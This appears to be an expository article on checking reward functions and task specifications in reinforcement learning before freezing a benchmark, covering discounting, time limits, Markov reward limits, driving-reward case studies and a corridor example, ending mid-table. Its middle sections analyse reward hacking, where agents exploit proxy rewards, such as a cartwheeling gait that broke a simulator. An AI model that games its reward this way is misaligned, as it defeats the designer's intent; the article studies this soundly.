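# Validating a reward function and its environment before fixing a reinforcement-learning task

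## What a reinforcement-learning task consists of and what freezing it fixes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, or *agent*, takes an action in an environment and gets back an observation and a number, the *reward*. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Researchers have trained Go programs, simulated walking robots, driving software and language models this way. Each project starts with someone deciding what earns reward and what rules the agent acts under, and a mistake in those decisions affects everything that follows.

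The *state* is the full condition of the environment at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard. The agent may observe only part of it. A robot arm, for example, might receive only its joint positions and velocities and one camera image. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. An *episode* is one run from a start state to the end, and a *trajectory* is the complete sequence of states and actions in that episode. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards.

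Many designers give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a power of a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 1 there is no discounting, but values that look close to 1 can still sharply reduce the weight of future rewards. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives figures for driving, where one step often lasts a tenth of a second. A reward is discounted to a tenth of its value when it is 2.2 seconds away at γ = 0.9, 22.9 seconds away at γ = 0.99, and about four minutes away at γ = 0.999.

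The environment and the policy both involve chance, so researchers judge a policy by its expected return, the average return over the trajectories it would produce from the start states. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) formally describes how a reward function and a discount factor together order trajectories by return and policies by expected return. This is the *reward ordering*, and changing either the reward function or the discount factor can change it.

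### The parts of a task specification

The *task specification* is everything the designer has to write down to define the problem: the reward function, the dynamics (how the state responds to an action, and how much time one step covers), the start states, the observations, the available actions, the termination rule, the time limit and the discount factor.

The termination rule and the time limit affect learning differently, and Gymnasium, an open-source library through which many researchers share environments, keeps them separate. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain the difference with a car that has to finish a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, nothing after the line counts, so a car that would have crashed a moment later loses nothing. If the episode only runs out of time at that point, the learner values the final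 state as though the race continued, so the best driving gives up some speed to keep the car on the road.

Termination rules also give the agent information about the task. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers tried to train agents from human judgements alone, with the reward function hidden. They found that ending an episode when the robot fell over already gave the agent some of this information, so they replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn.

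A time limit can change which behaviour is best even when the rewards stay the same. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small grid that has two goal cells in opposite corners, one with a reward of 50 and the other with a reward of 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, and standing still gives 0. With three steps per episode, an agent that starts too far from both goals does best to stand still, because moving would lower its total reward without reaching a goal. Without the limit, it does best to walk to the goal worth 50. The same researchers also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the remaining time included in its observations. It learned to throw itself forward and fall just as the episode ended. This is excellent for covering distance within the episode, but useless if the designer wanted a robot that keeps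 hopping.

Knox illustrates the effect of the discount factor, γ, with a state that has two loops leading out of it and back, each two steps long. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step, and the right loop gives a reward of 2 on its second. One circuit is therefore worth 1 on the left and 2γ on the right, so the left loop is best when γ is below 0.5 and the right loop is best when γ is above 0.5. A similar issue arises with language models that reason at length. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a worked example in which, for any discount factor above a threshold, the best policy is fully accurate and the shortest of the fully accurate policies. Below such a threshold, discounting can favour a policy that answers sooner but is right less often.

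Observations and actions get less attention than they deserve. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) examined design choices for simulated walking, including the state representation, start states, control frequency, action space and joint torque limits. They conclude that these choices matter a great deal and help to explain why many reinforcement-learning results are brittle. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) give a clear example in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. In a never-ending version of Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, the observed angles could grow without bound. When the researchers wrapped the angles into a single turn without changing the dynamics, three of the four algorithms they tested improved by between 347 and 1,608 per cent on their measure.

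Tasks for language-model agents have the same parts under other names. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) describes a system that generates command-line tasks. Each task is a directory containing an instruction, an environment set-up, a *reference solution* (a worked answer that shows the task makes sense), test scripts that record the reward, and a file of resource limits. The set-up fixes the start state and much of the dynamics. The test scripts act as the *verifier*, the program that inspects the agent's work and assigns the reward. Time limits can also apply to single actions. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), one command may run for at most 1,800 seconds, and the tool description states this limit so the model can plan around it.

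### Reward, performance metric and shaping

The designer usually has a measure of success that is independent of the reward, called the *performance metric*, such as laps completed, collisions per kilometre or the share of problems solved. *MLREF* (2026), on the use of language models to write reward functions, keeps the two formally separate. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate reward function, and a fitness function outside the set of candidates scores the resulting policy.

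The measure used to score policies and the objective the agent maximises can rank policies differently even when both add up the same rewards. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) scored policies on the undiscounted sum of rewards over 12 steps, while the agent maximised a discounted sum with no step limit. One of the paper's small environments contains a large reward and a small one. With a high discount factor, the agent's best policy goes for the large reward first, and the 12 steps run out before it can collect the small one. With a low discount factor, the best policy takes the small reward first and has time to collect both, so it scores higher.

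The discount factor in that experiment is a setting of the learner, so it is part of the method being tested. Knox distinguishes the algorithm's discount factor from the problem's, which determines how to calculate the return when scoring a policy. Lowering the algorithm's discount factor makes learning more stable. The two are easy to confuse because code often has a single variable called gamma. For tasks that end, Knox recommends leaving the problem undiscounted and using whatever discount factor the algorithm needs.

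*Shaping reward* calls for the same separation. It is extra reward that guides learning, such as a small bonus for keeping near the centre of the lane, and it does not measure whether the drive went well. Some forms are safer than others (potential-based shaping, under stated conditions, leaves the best policies unchanged), but all of them exist to help the agent learn. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat shaping as part of the solution and the true reward as part of the problem, which should not change to suit the current policy. They also acknowledge that the boundary can be hard to draw when nobody has written down the true objective, as nobody has for driving. Knox recommends writing the unshaped reward function first, keeping any shaping in a second function, and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while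 the true return does not, the agent is learning to collect the shaping reward rather than to drive better.

### Why researchers freeze a task

A *frozen task* is a task specification that does not change while researchers compare methods on it. Freezing matters because a trained policy is, as Reda and colleagues put it, the joint product of the algorithm and the environment. If both differ between two experiments, researchers cannot tell which one caused the difference in scores. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), which introduced the library that Gymnasium later replaced, adopted strict version numbers because results from before and after a change to an environment cannot be compared. In Gymnasium, too, any change in an environment's behaviour should raise its version number.

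Even small changes to a task's setup can make scores incomparable. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* ran existing terminal tasks in their original containers but gave the agent a different tool for entering commands. The paper rightly warns, as not everyone does, that its scores are therefore not comparable with the public leaderboard.

Wan and colleagues show that changing a task's rules can change the learned behaviour. They took standard simulated robot tasks, removed the time limit, kept the reset after a fall and added a penalty of 10 for each fall. When tested under these new rules, policies trained under them scored higher than policies the same algorithms had learned in the original episodic version. The higher-scoring policies fell more often but collected more reward overall. A researcher who reported both sets of scores simply as "Hopper" would be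 comparing results from two different tasks.

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the time limit should be a setting the learning system can tune, rather than a fixed part of the task, because it strongly affects how often an untrained agent reaches the goal by chance. The argument is sound for the tasks in that paper, where the aim is to reach a target as quickly as possible and the limit only determines when to restart the agent. It does not apply to tasks with a real deadline. Pardo and colleagues make a useful distinction between a limit that defines the period over which performance counts, which is part of the environment, and a limit that serves only to vary the agent's experience, which is a training aid. Researchers should freeze the first kind and can leave the second to each method, provided they report it.

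A task can be frozen only if its specification is written down, and often it is not. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them closely. Only 1 of the 10 thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time-step duration. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details by corresponding with the authors. Ten papers from one field is a small sample, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the link they suggest between such gaps and badly designed rewards is a conjecture. But another group could not have rebuilt those nine tasks from the papers alone, so it could not have run a rival method on them.

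In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) want designers to also record the reasons for their choices, in a document updated after deployment. Their example is the planning horizon of a self-driving car. If it is too short, the car may learn to brake hard just before each stop sign; if it is too long, the car may crawl along to prepare for congestion miles ahead. A later reader who saw only the number in a configuration file would not know that anyone had considered these effects.

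Freezing makes a comparison consistent. It does nothing to make the task a good one, and repairs get expensive afterwards, because every method already tested has to run again. So the designer has three questions to settle first:

- Does the reward rank behaviours as the designer does?
- Can some policy carry out the *intended strategy*, the behaviour that the designer wants the task to reward most, within the rules and the time limit (is it *feasible*)? And will a learner of the kind under study find it within the training budget (is it *discoverable*)?
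- Does any *unintended strategy*, one that earns a high return without doing what the designer wanted, score higher?

### A corridor with a charging pad

In an example small enough to check by hand, a robot has to travel along a corridor from cell 0 to cell 12, with a charging pad on the way. The designer's first draft follows.

| Part of the specification | First draft |
|---|---|
| Reward function | 10 for reaching cell 12; 1 for each arrival at the charging pad on cell 2 |
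| Dynamics | A move shifts the robot by one cell and never fails; a move left from cell 0 has no effect |
| Start state | Cell 0 |
| Observations | The current cell and the number of steps left |
| Actions | Move left, move right, stay |
| Termination rule | The episode ends when the robot reaches cell 12 |
| Time limit | 60 steps |
| Discount factor | None (γ = 1) |

An arrival means stepping onto the pad from a neighbouring cell, so a robot that stays there gets no further reward until it leaves and comes back. The reward for the pad is the kind of small bonus that designers add without much thought.

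Four ways of behaving matter here, and the designer prefers them in this order:

1. going straight to the goal;
2. looping at the pad, stepping off and on again, and then finishing;
3. staying still;
4. looping at the pad for ever, which in practice means until the 60 steps run out.

The second robot does the job but wastes time. The third does nothing, although it avoids wear. This ranking comes from the designer and does not appear in any line of the table.

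## What it means for a reward to rank behaviour as the designer intends

The corridor's designer has one ranking of the four strategies, and their returns give a second. Whether the two rankings agree depends on the standard the designer sets, because a reward function can meet a weak standard of agreement and fail a stronger one.

### From the best policy to the whole ranking

The weakest standard covers only the top of the ranking: the policy with the highest expected return should be the one the designer likes most. This is very easy to meet. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any deterministic policy that looks only at the current state, some reward function makes that policy the best one. (Paying 1 for every action the policy would take and 0 for all others will do it.)

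The corridor shows how little this can be worth. Suppose the designer adds a charge of 0.6 for every step, moving or not. Another visit to the charging pad takes two steps, so it costs 1.2 and earns 1. Looping no longer pays, and going straight to the goal is now the best policy, as intended. The bottom of the ranking is still wrong:

| Strategy | Designer's rank | Return with the step charge |
|---|---|---|
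| Go straight to the goal | 1 | 3.8 |
| Loop at the pad, then finish on step 60 | 2 | -1 |
| Stay still | 3 | -36 |
| Loop at the pad until time runs out | 4 | -6 |

A learner that has not yet reached cell 12 can choose only among strategies that never finish, and the one that earns the most reward is the one the designer likes least. If the training budget runs out then, the researcher is left with a robot that shuttles on and off a charging pad, even though the reward function's best policy is right. Skalse and Abate reject the weak standard because a learning algorithm seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment. The reward therefore has to rank mediocre policies correctly too, since the algorithm may produce one of them.

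A stronger standard requires that, of any two trajectories from the same start, the one the designer prefers has the higher return. This is still not enough, because the same policy can produce different trajectories by chance. Muslimani and colleagues use a driving example with three trajectories: a safe drive with a return of 10, a car that stays parked with 0, and a crash with -50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. If the crash has a return of -200 instead, the three trajectories keep their order, but the policy's expected return falls to -11 and it ranks below staying parked. A designer who compared only single trajectories would approve both reward functions, even though the first ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above one that stays parked.

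The strongest standard is therefore that the reward ranks all gambles over trajectories as the designer intends. This includes the ranking of trajectories, since a single trajectory is a gamble with one outcome. Agreement on every *policy* in a given environment is slightly weaker, because policies cannot produce every gamble. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a change that shows the difference. Where an action can lead to several next states, the designer moves reward from one to another without changing the average. If a step lands on wet or dry ground with equal chance, a reward of 1 for either gives every policy the same expected return as a reward of 2 for wet and 0 for dry, but the second version ranks the wet trajectory above the dry one. This doesn't harm a learner that maximises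 expected return, but it can mislead a designer who is comparing individual recordings.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the whole ranking. Potential-based shaping can also do so, under a condition. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a score. Over an endless trajectory, the discounted terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the start state, so the returns of all trajectories from the same start shift by the same amount. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, with no time limit, shaping preserves the ranking of gambles if and only if they share the same distribution of start states. With a time limit, a term γᵀΦ(s_T) for the final state also remains, and unless Φ is zero there, it can reorder strategies that end in different states.

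### Rankings that no Markov reward can express

A reward function cannot always match the designer's ranking, even if the designer chooses the numbers well. Most reward functions are *Markov*, meaning that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such a function can express. They start from a small grid with a goal cell and a fire cell. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than waiting at the start for ever, so they wanted richer notions of a task, and they define three:

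- a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher expected return than every policy outside the set (in a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie);
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also leave pairs unranked.

For all three, they found tasks that no Markov reward function expresses. One counterexample works for each kind, and it needs only two states and two actions. Picture an agent that passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants one press of each colour, in either order. Write r₁ and b₁ for the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ for those in the second. Red-then-blue has to beat red-then-red:

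r₁ + γb₂ > r₁ + γr₂, so b₂ > r₂.

Blue-then-red also has to beat blue-then-blue:

b₁ + γr₂ > b₁ + γb₂, so r₂ > b₂.

The two cannot both hold, whatever the discount factor, because the right button in the second room depends on what happened in the first, and the reward for the second room cannot depend on that history. "Keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is" fails on an open grid for similar reasons.

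Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose policies at random, so these shares are a poor guide to how often a designer's actual intention is inexpressible, but they do suggest that the button task is not an isolated case.

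The more useful half of the paper is a procedure that builds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. For each policy, the procedure computes how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Multiplying each count by the matching reward and adding the results gives the expected return. Because expected return is linear in the rewards, which are the unknowns, "policy A should beat policy B" becomes a linear inequality. A standard solver then looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin. If that margin is above zero, the solution is a suitable reward function; otherwise, none exists.

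The procedure only needs to compare a set of acceptable policies with the other policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any series of one-state improvements from a bad policy to the best one has to pass through one of these.

The procedure assumes a finite environment with known dynamics, which rules out most simulated robots and nearly all tasks for language-model agents. The trajectory version requires less, because its inequalities involve only the steps in the listed trajectories. A designer with a few recordings and a reward that is a weighted sum of features could run it in an afternoon. Allowing rewards to take any value also matters, because Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with a fixed, finite set of reward values is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

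A designer's ranking can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A reward that ranks behaviour correctly under one version of the dynamics therefore needs another check if the dynamics change. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a preference relation also under-determines a reward function without further commitments. Even when the procedure succeeds, the solver returns one of many candidates, and the others may treat unlisted behaviour quite differently.

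When no reward function ranks behaviour as intended, the usual remedy is to add memory to the state. If the second room's state includes the colour of the first press, a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour is enough. In the corridor, a bonus paid only on the first visit to the pad would need one extra bit to record whether the robot has been there.

A *reward machine* provides this kind of memory through a few internal states, moving between them as named events occur. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives an example in which an agent in a simulated office must complete sub-tasks in a set order and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 as it reaches each in turn. The drawback of a standard reward machine is that someone has to write the function that detects the named events.

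Designers sometimes deliberately exclude memory from the reward function. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports that the second version of Meta-World, a suite of 50 robot-arm tasks, required reward functions that do not depend on earlier states or hidden variables. That rule is reasonable for reaching and pushing, but it would be a poor one for a task whose point is the order of the steps. If a task needs memory, it is best added before the task is frozen and included in the observations. Otherwise a learner that sees only the current observation cannot tell which button to press, and the comparison will favour methods that keep their own memory.

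### Which intentions a single number can hold

Adding memory does not make every intention expressible as a reward. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

Suppose a designer's preferences over gambles on histories satisfy four axioms from classical utility theory. The designer can compare any two gambles (completeness) and never ranks them in a circle (transitivity). Mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which is better (independence). For any gamble ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good (continuity). These axioms are enough to guarantee a reward equal to the utility gained at each step, but that reward may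 depend on the entire history.

A fifth axiom makes the reward Markov. Putting the same step before two options may multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, but it may not reverse the preference. That factor becomes the discount, and it can differ from one step to the next. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. The button task breaks the fifth axiom, a kind of failure that memory repairs, because pressing red first reverses which second press is better.

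Limits on averages violate a different axiom, independence. Suppose a designer wants the fastest driving that keeps collisions to at most 1 per thousand trips. Policy A scores 5 for speed with no collisions, and policy B scores 10 with 2 collisions per thousand trips. B is over the limit, so the designer prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss before each trip decides whether the car stays in the garage, for a score of 0. A then averages 2.5 with no collisions, and B averages 5 with 1 collision per thousand trips. Both are within the limit, so the designer prefers B. Mixing the same third option into both policies has reversed the preference, which independence rules out. No reward function, with or without memory, can reproduce this reversal, because the expected return of a mixture is always the mixture of the expected returns.

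Skalse and Abate prove a similar limit. A single reward can rank policies the same way as a combination of several reward signals only if that combination is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Except in degenerate cases, putting safety first and using speed only to break ties does not qualify, and neither does judging a policy by its worst score or counting how many targets it meets. They also prove that a Markov reward typically cannot express requirements about what the agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start".

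Aversion to risk is easier to handle. A designer may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. If the designer wants to maximise, say, the expected square root of the total, the preference satisfies the first four axioms, and the state only has to include a running total. The reward at each step is then the increase in the square root of that total.

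The two groups largely agree on the mathematics. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal that breaks the axioms as outside the hypothesis, whereas Skalse and Abate treat it as an ordinary task that rewards cannot express. The second reading is more useful to someone about to fix a task, because limits on collisions, cost or energy are among the most common things designers want. If the reward only penalises collisions, the learner will exceed the limit whenever the gain in speed outweighs the penalty. The designer can either accept this trade-off or leave the limit out of the reward and report it as a separate performance metric.

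### Hackable pairs of rewards

Where the designer's preferences do fit a reward function, the one in the code may still be an approximation, or *proxy*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising the proxy return can lower the true one. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

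J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Ties do not count. An *unhackable* proxy may therefore miss distinctions that the designer cares about, provided it never reverses one. This is more lenient than asking for the same ranking.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable over the eight possible choices of rooms, because no choice scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

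The proxy becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has a higher proxy return than one that always cleans the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but a lower true return (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, and neither is trivial (a trivial reward gives every policy the same expected return), they rank all policies identically, as the strict standard requires.

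When policies may remember the past, there is a short proof that two non-trivial rewards rank all policies identically if they never put two policies in opposite orders. Under this condition, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A mixture of the two follows the best policy for the whole episode with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected returns rise from their minimum to their maximum. Any policy π therefore has the same expected return as the mixture at some λ = α under the first reward and at some λ = β under the second. If α and β differed, one reward would rank π above the mixture halfway between them and the other would rank π below it, which contradicts the condition. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rankings are the same.

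For policies without memory, the proof is geometric and covers any set of policies that contains a region of the policy space, however small. It still applies when the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

Skalse and colleagues show that, for any reward function and almost any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement of the theorem, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. With only two policies, for instance, a non-trivial proxy either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses them.

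The same paper extends the idea from rewards to dynamics. Two versions of the dynamics are *exploitable* if one policy beats another under the first version but loses to it under the second, with the reward unchanged. This is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and unlike with rewards, there is no general guarantee of avoiding it even on finite sets. When a simulator stands in for a real robot or road, even a perfect reward function can therefore rank policies wrongly. The problem doesn't arise for a task that exists only as a benchmark, because there are no real dynamics for the simulator to misrepresent.

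### Does the theorem make validation hopeless?

Nobody writes down exactly what they want, but this is a weaker reason than it seems to conclude that every reward function is hackable, that training on it will go wrong, and that checking it beforehand is a waste of time.

The reward in the code can differ from what the designer wants. It surely does for a self-driving car, but it need not for a board game, where winning is the entire aim. Skalse and colleagues would argue that any narrow task reward is hackable when measured against the designer's broader values. That is true, but a researcher comparing learning methods in a simulated corridor only needs the reward to match the aim of the task, which is much simpler to specify.

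The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a hackable reward will go wrong. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference in true return is tiny and no learner would ever produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and note that some reversals are harmless. For example, a complicated policy with a low proxy return and a high true return is unlikely to turn up in training, so little is lost by ranking it too low. They say hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", but they also cite experiments in which other researchers built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to hacking in five.

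Validation does not have to prove that a reward is unhackable, because some weaker guarantees are also useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy under the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a trusted reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated to a known degree, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. This protects the policy if the assumed correlation is right, but a designer without access to the true reward will find that hard to establish.

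That leaves the set of policies, which is the subject of the best-known reply to the theorem. Any real experiment produces a finite number of policies, and on finite sets weaker agreement is possible. The reply is correct but of limited help, because the theorem for finite sets guarantees only that some proxy avoids reversals on a given set. The designer's proxy may not be one that does, and nobody knows the set before training.

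The set of policies that the reward must rank correctly also grows as learners improve. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Researchers had tested algorithms on it for years before better optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait that scored far above earlier results and broke the simulator. A comparison of learning methods is a search for better optimisers, so if the designer checks the ranking only on policies that one familiar algorithm produced in a pilot run, the check may not cover the policies of whichever method wins.

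## Testing the ranking before any training

A designer can check whether a reward function ranks trajectories as intended before training anything, because computing a return requires only the reward function and a trajectory, which can be written by hand. Designers more commonly train a policy on the reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* how this misleads. A good reward can look bad because the learning algorithm failed to optimise it. The policy can also behave well despite an error in the reward. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A highest and C above B. The trained agent goes to A, as intended, so nobody notices the error until a change in the environment makes A unreachable and the agent goes to C instead. Comparing the returns for B and C before training would have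 exposed the error.

### Pairs whose order is beyond dispute

Knox and colleagues describe the simplest version of this check. The designer writes down two trajectories, one of which everybody concerned would prefer, computes both returns, and looks at whether the preferred one has the higher return. If ≺ means "is less preferred than", the requirement is

A ≺ B if and only if G(A) < G(B).

People are bad at scoring drives consistently but can often tell at once which of two is better, and the test needs only that comparison. If the reward function ranks even one pair the wrong way round, that proves it has a flaw but doesn't show how serious the flaw is, so it makes sense to start with pairs where people strongly prefer one drive. On a task checked by a program, the pair might be a correct solution and a plausible but wrong one. The verifier then supplies the returns, which may contain errors.

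Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They estimated both returns for 9 of the 10 publications they studied closely, leaving out one whose task appears to make collisions impossible. In 7 of those 9, the car that crashed had the higher return.

The arithmetic for one of the seven shows how this happens. The reward function published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, pays 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 for moving fully onto the pavement, 2 for moving fully into the other lane, and, by Knox and colleagues' account, 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1 km route at 60 km/h, the returns are:

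- parked car: 0;
- crash at the halfway point, in the wrong lane: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501;
- completed drive: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003.

The crash lowers the return by 502, and 500 of that is lost reward for distance the car no longer covers. Another of the seven reward functions gives the same penalty of 50 for a collision and for running out of time, and it also penalizes a stationary car at every step for falling short of its target speed. The return is about −3,711 for staying parked and about 175 for crashing.

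These estimates rest on assumptions, such as a 1 km route where the paper gave no length and faultless driving up to the collision. Knox and colleagues print every calculation so that readers can change the assumptions. They expect the qualitative results to hold, which is reasonable given how wide the gaps are. One of the seven papers is about a racing video game, where road-safety standards do not apply, but leaving it out still gives six failures in eight.

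Many of these reward functions score how the car drives as well as the outcome. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed used shaping, and thought 2 more arguably did. The shaping terms included penalties for straying from the centre of the lane, changing lanes and steering in any direction but straight ahead. Avoiding these behaviours usually goes with good driving, but it is easy to write a pair of trajectories in which the better driver does one of them. For example, one car changes lanes to keep clear of a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably, while the other stays in its lane and passes close by.

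The count of 13 is a judgement, because papers seldom label their shaping terms. Eight of the 13 were among the 10 that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight described its shaping separately from its true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. A designer who keeps the two separate can compute the returns of each pair with and without the shaping. The shaping has changed the task if it changes the order of any pair.

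Ties can also reveal faults. If two drives differ only in how roughly the car accelerates but have equal returns, the reward function omits passenger comfort. Knox and colleagues found at least one such omission in all 10 reward functions, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. The opposite fault is counting a single difference twice, for example by penalising both collisions and the cost of repairs in separate terms.

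### How much risk the returns justify

Two of the nine driving rewards do place the crash below the parked car. They may still not place it low enough to rule out a policy that crashes too often. To test this, Knox and colleagues use three trajectories: A is a gamble that fails, B is the safe default of not gambling, and C is a gamble that succeeds. They then look for the probability of success p at which gambling and not gambling have the same expected return:

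G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A).

Subtracting G(A) from both sides and dividing gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A)).

Any policy that succeeds more often than this has a higher expected return than the safe default. The designer then has to decide whether a person would accept the same odds.

One of the two rewards that passed the first test is for crossing a road junction. It charges 0.01 for every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and it pays 1 for getting across. If a crossing takes 4 seconds and the time limit is 20 seconds, success returns 0.8, waiting returns −1 and a crash halfway returns −10.1. So

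p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835.

A car that crashes on 16 per cent of its attempts therefore has a higher expected return than one that waits. Dividing p, the probability of a successful crossing, by 1 − p gives about 5.06 successful crossings per crash. If the attempt that ends in the crash counts as half a crossing, and each crossing is 20 metres, the car covers about 0.11 km per collision.

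Knox and colleagues compared such figures with accident rates for American drivers. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as they estimate such a teenager does would score higher than never driving. The estimate is rough because it is based on police-reported collisions for the age group, which leave out many small ones, and multiplies the risk by 37 to allow for alcohol. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

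The same equation can expose flaws unrelated to accidents. Suppose the reward is the share of the route covered. A taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that completes half its trips but cancels the others before setting off both have an expected return of 0.5. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the second service. A check on single trips could miss this flaw, because the reward may well rank a whole trip, half a trip and no trip in an order the designer accepts.

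The designer can also start from an acceptable risk and work out the penalty. The comparison with the drunk teenager implies roughly 2,000 km per collision, or about 100,000 successful 20-metre crossings for every crash. Each success yields 1.8 more reward than waiting, so the crash penalty would have to be around 180,000, compared with 10 in the published reward.

A penalty of that size can keep an untrained car from learning to drive. The car crashes often at first, so it learns, correctly, that at its current skill it does best not to move, and it never gets the practice it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that a designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or put the leniency into a separate shaping reward. They also point out that the penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it currently drives, so no single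 lenient value is right throughout training. They propose setting the true penalty to match the level of risk people would tolerate, training at first with a smaller penalty, and raising it until it reaches the true value.

The proposal seems to put the leniency in the right place, but it is unclear whether it works, because Knox and colleagues did not test such a schedule. They also leave for future work showing that agents can learn from driving rewards that pass these checks. Even if a reward ranks every drive correctly, there may be no available algorithm that can learn to drive from it.

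### The corridor under three reward functions

The corridor from the first section is small enough to test in full. The first draft of the reward gives 10 for reaching the goal and 1 for every arrival at the charging pad. A robot that goes straight to the goal takes 12 of the 60 steps and crosses the pad once, for a return of 11. A robot that uses the other 48 steps to visit the pad 24 more times, then reaches the goal on the last step, gets 10 + 25 = 35. A robot that never finishes arrives at the pad on step 2 and on every second step after that, for a return of 30.

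The table also includes two possible fixes. In the first, the pad gives a reward only once per episode. In the second, the pad gives no reward and every move has a penalty of 0.1, while standing still has no penalty.

| Strategy, in the designer's order | First draft | Pad pays once | Pad pays nothing, moves cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 11 | 11 | 8.8 |
| Loop at the pad, then finish on step 60 | 35 | 11 | 4 |
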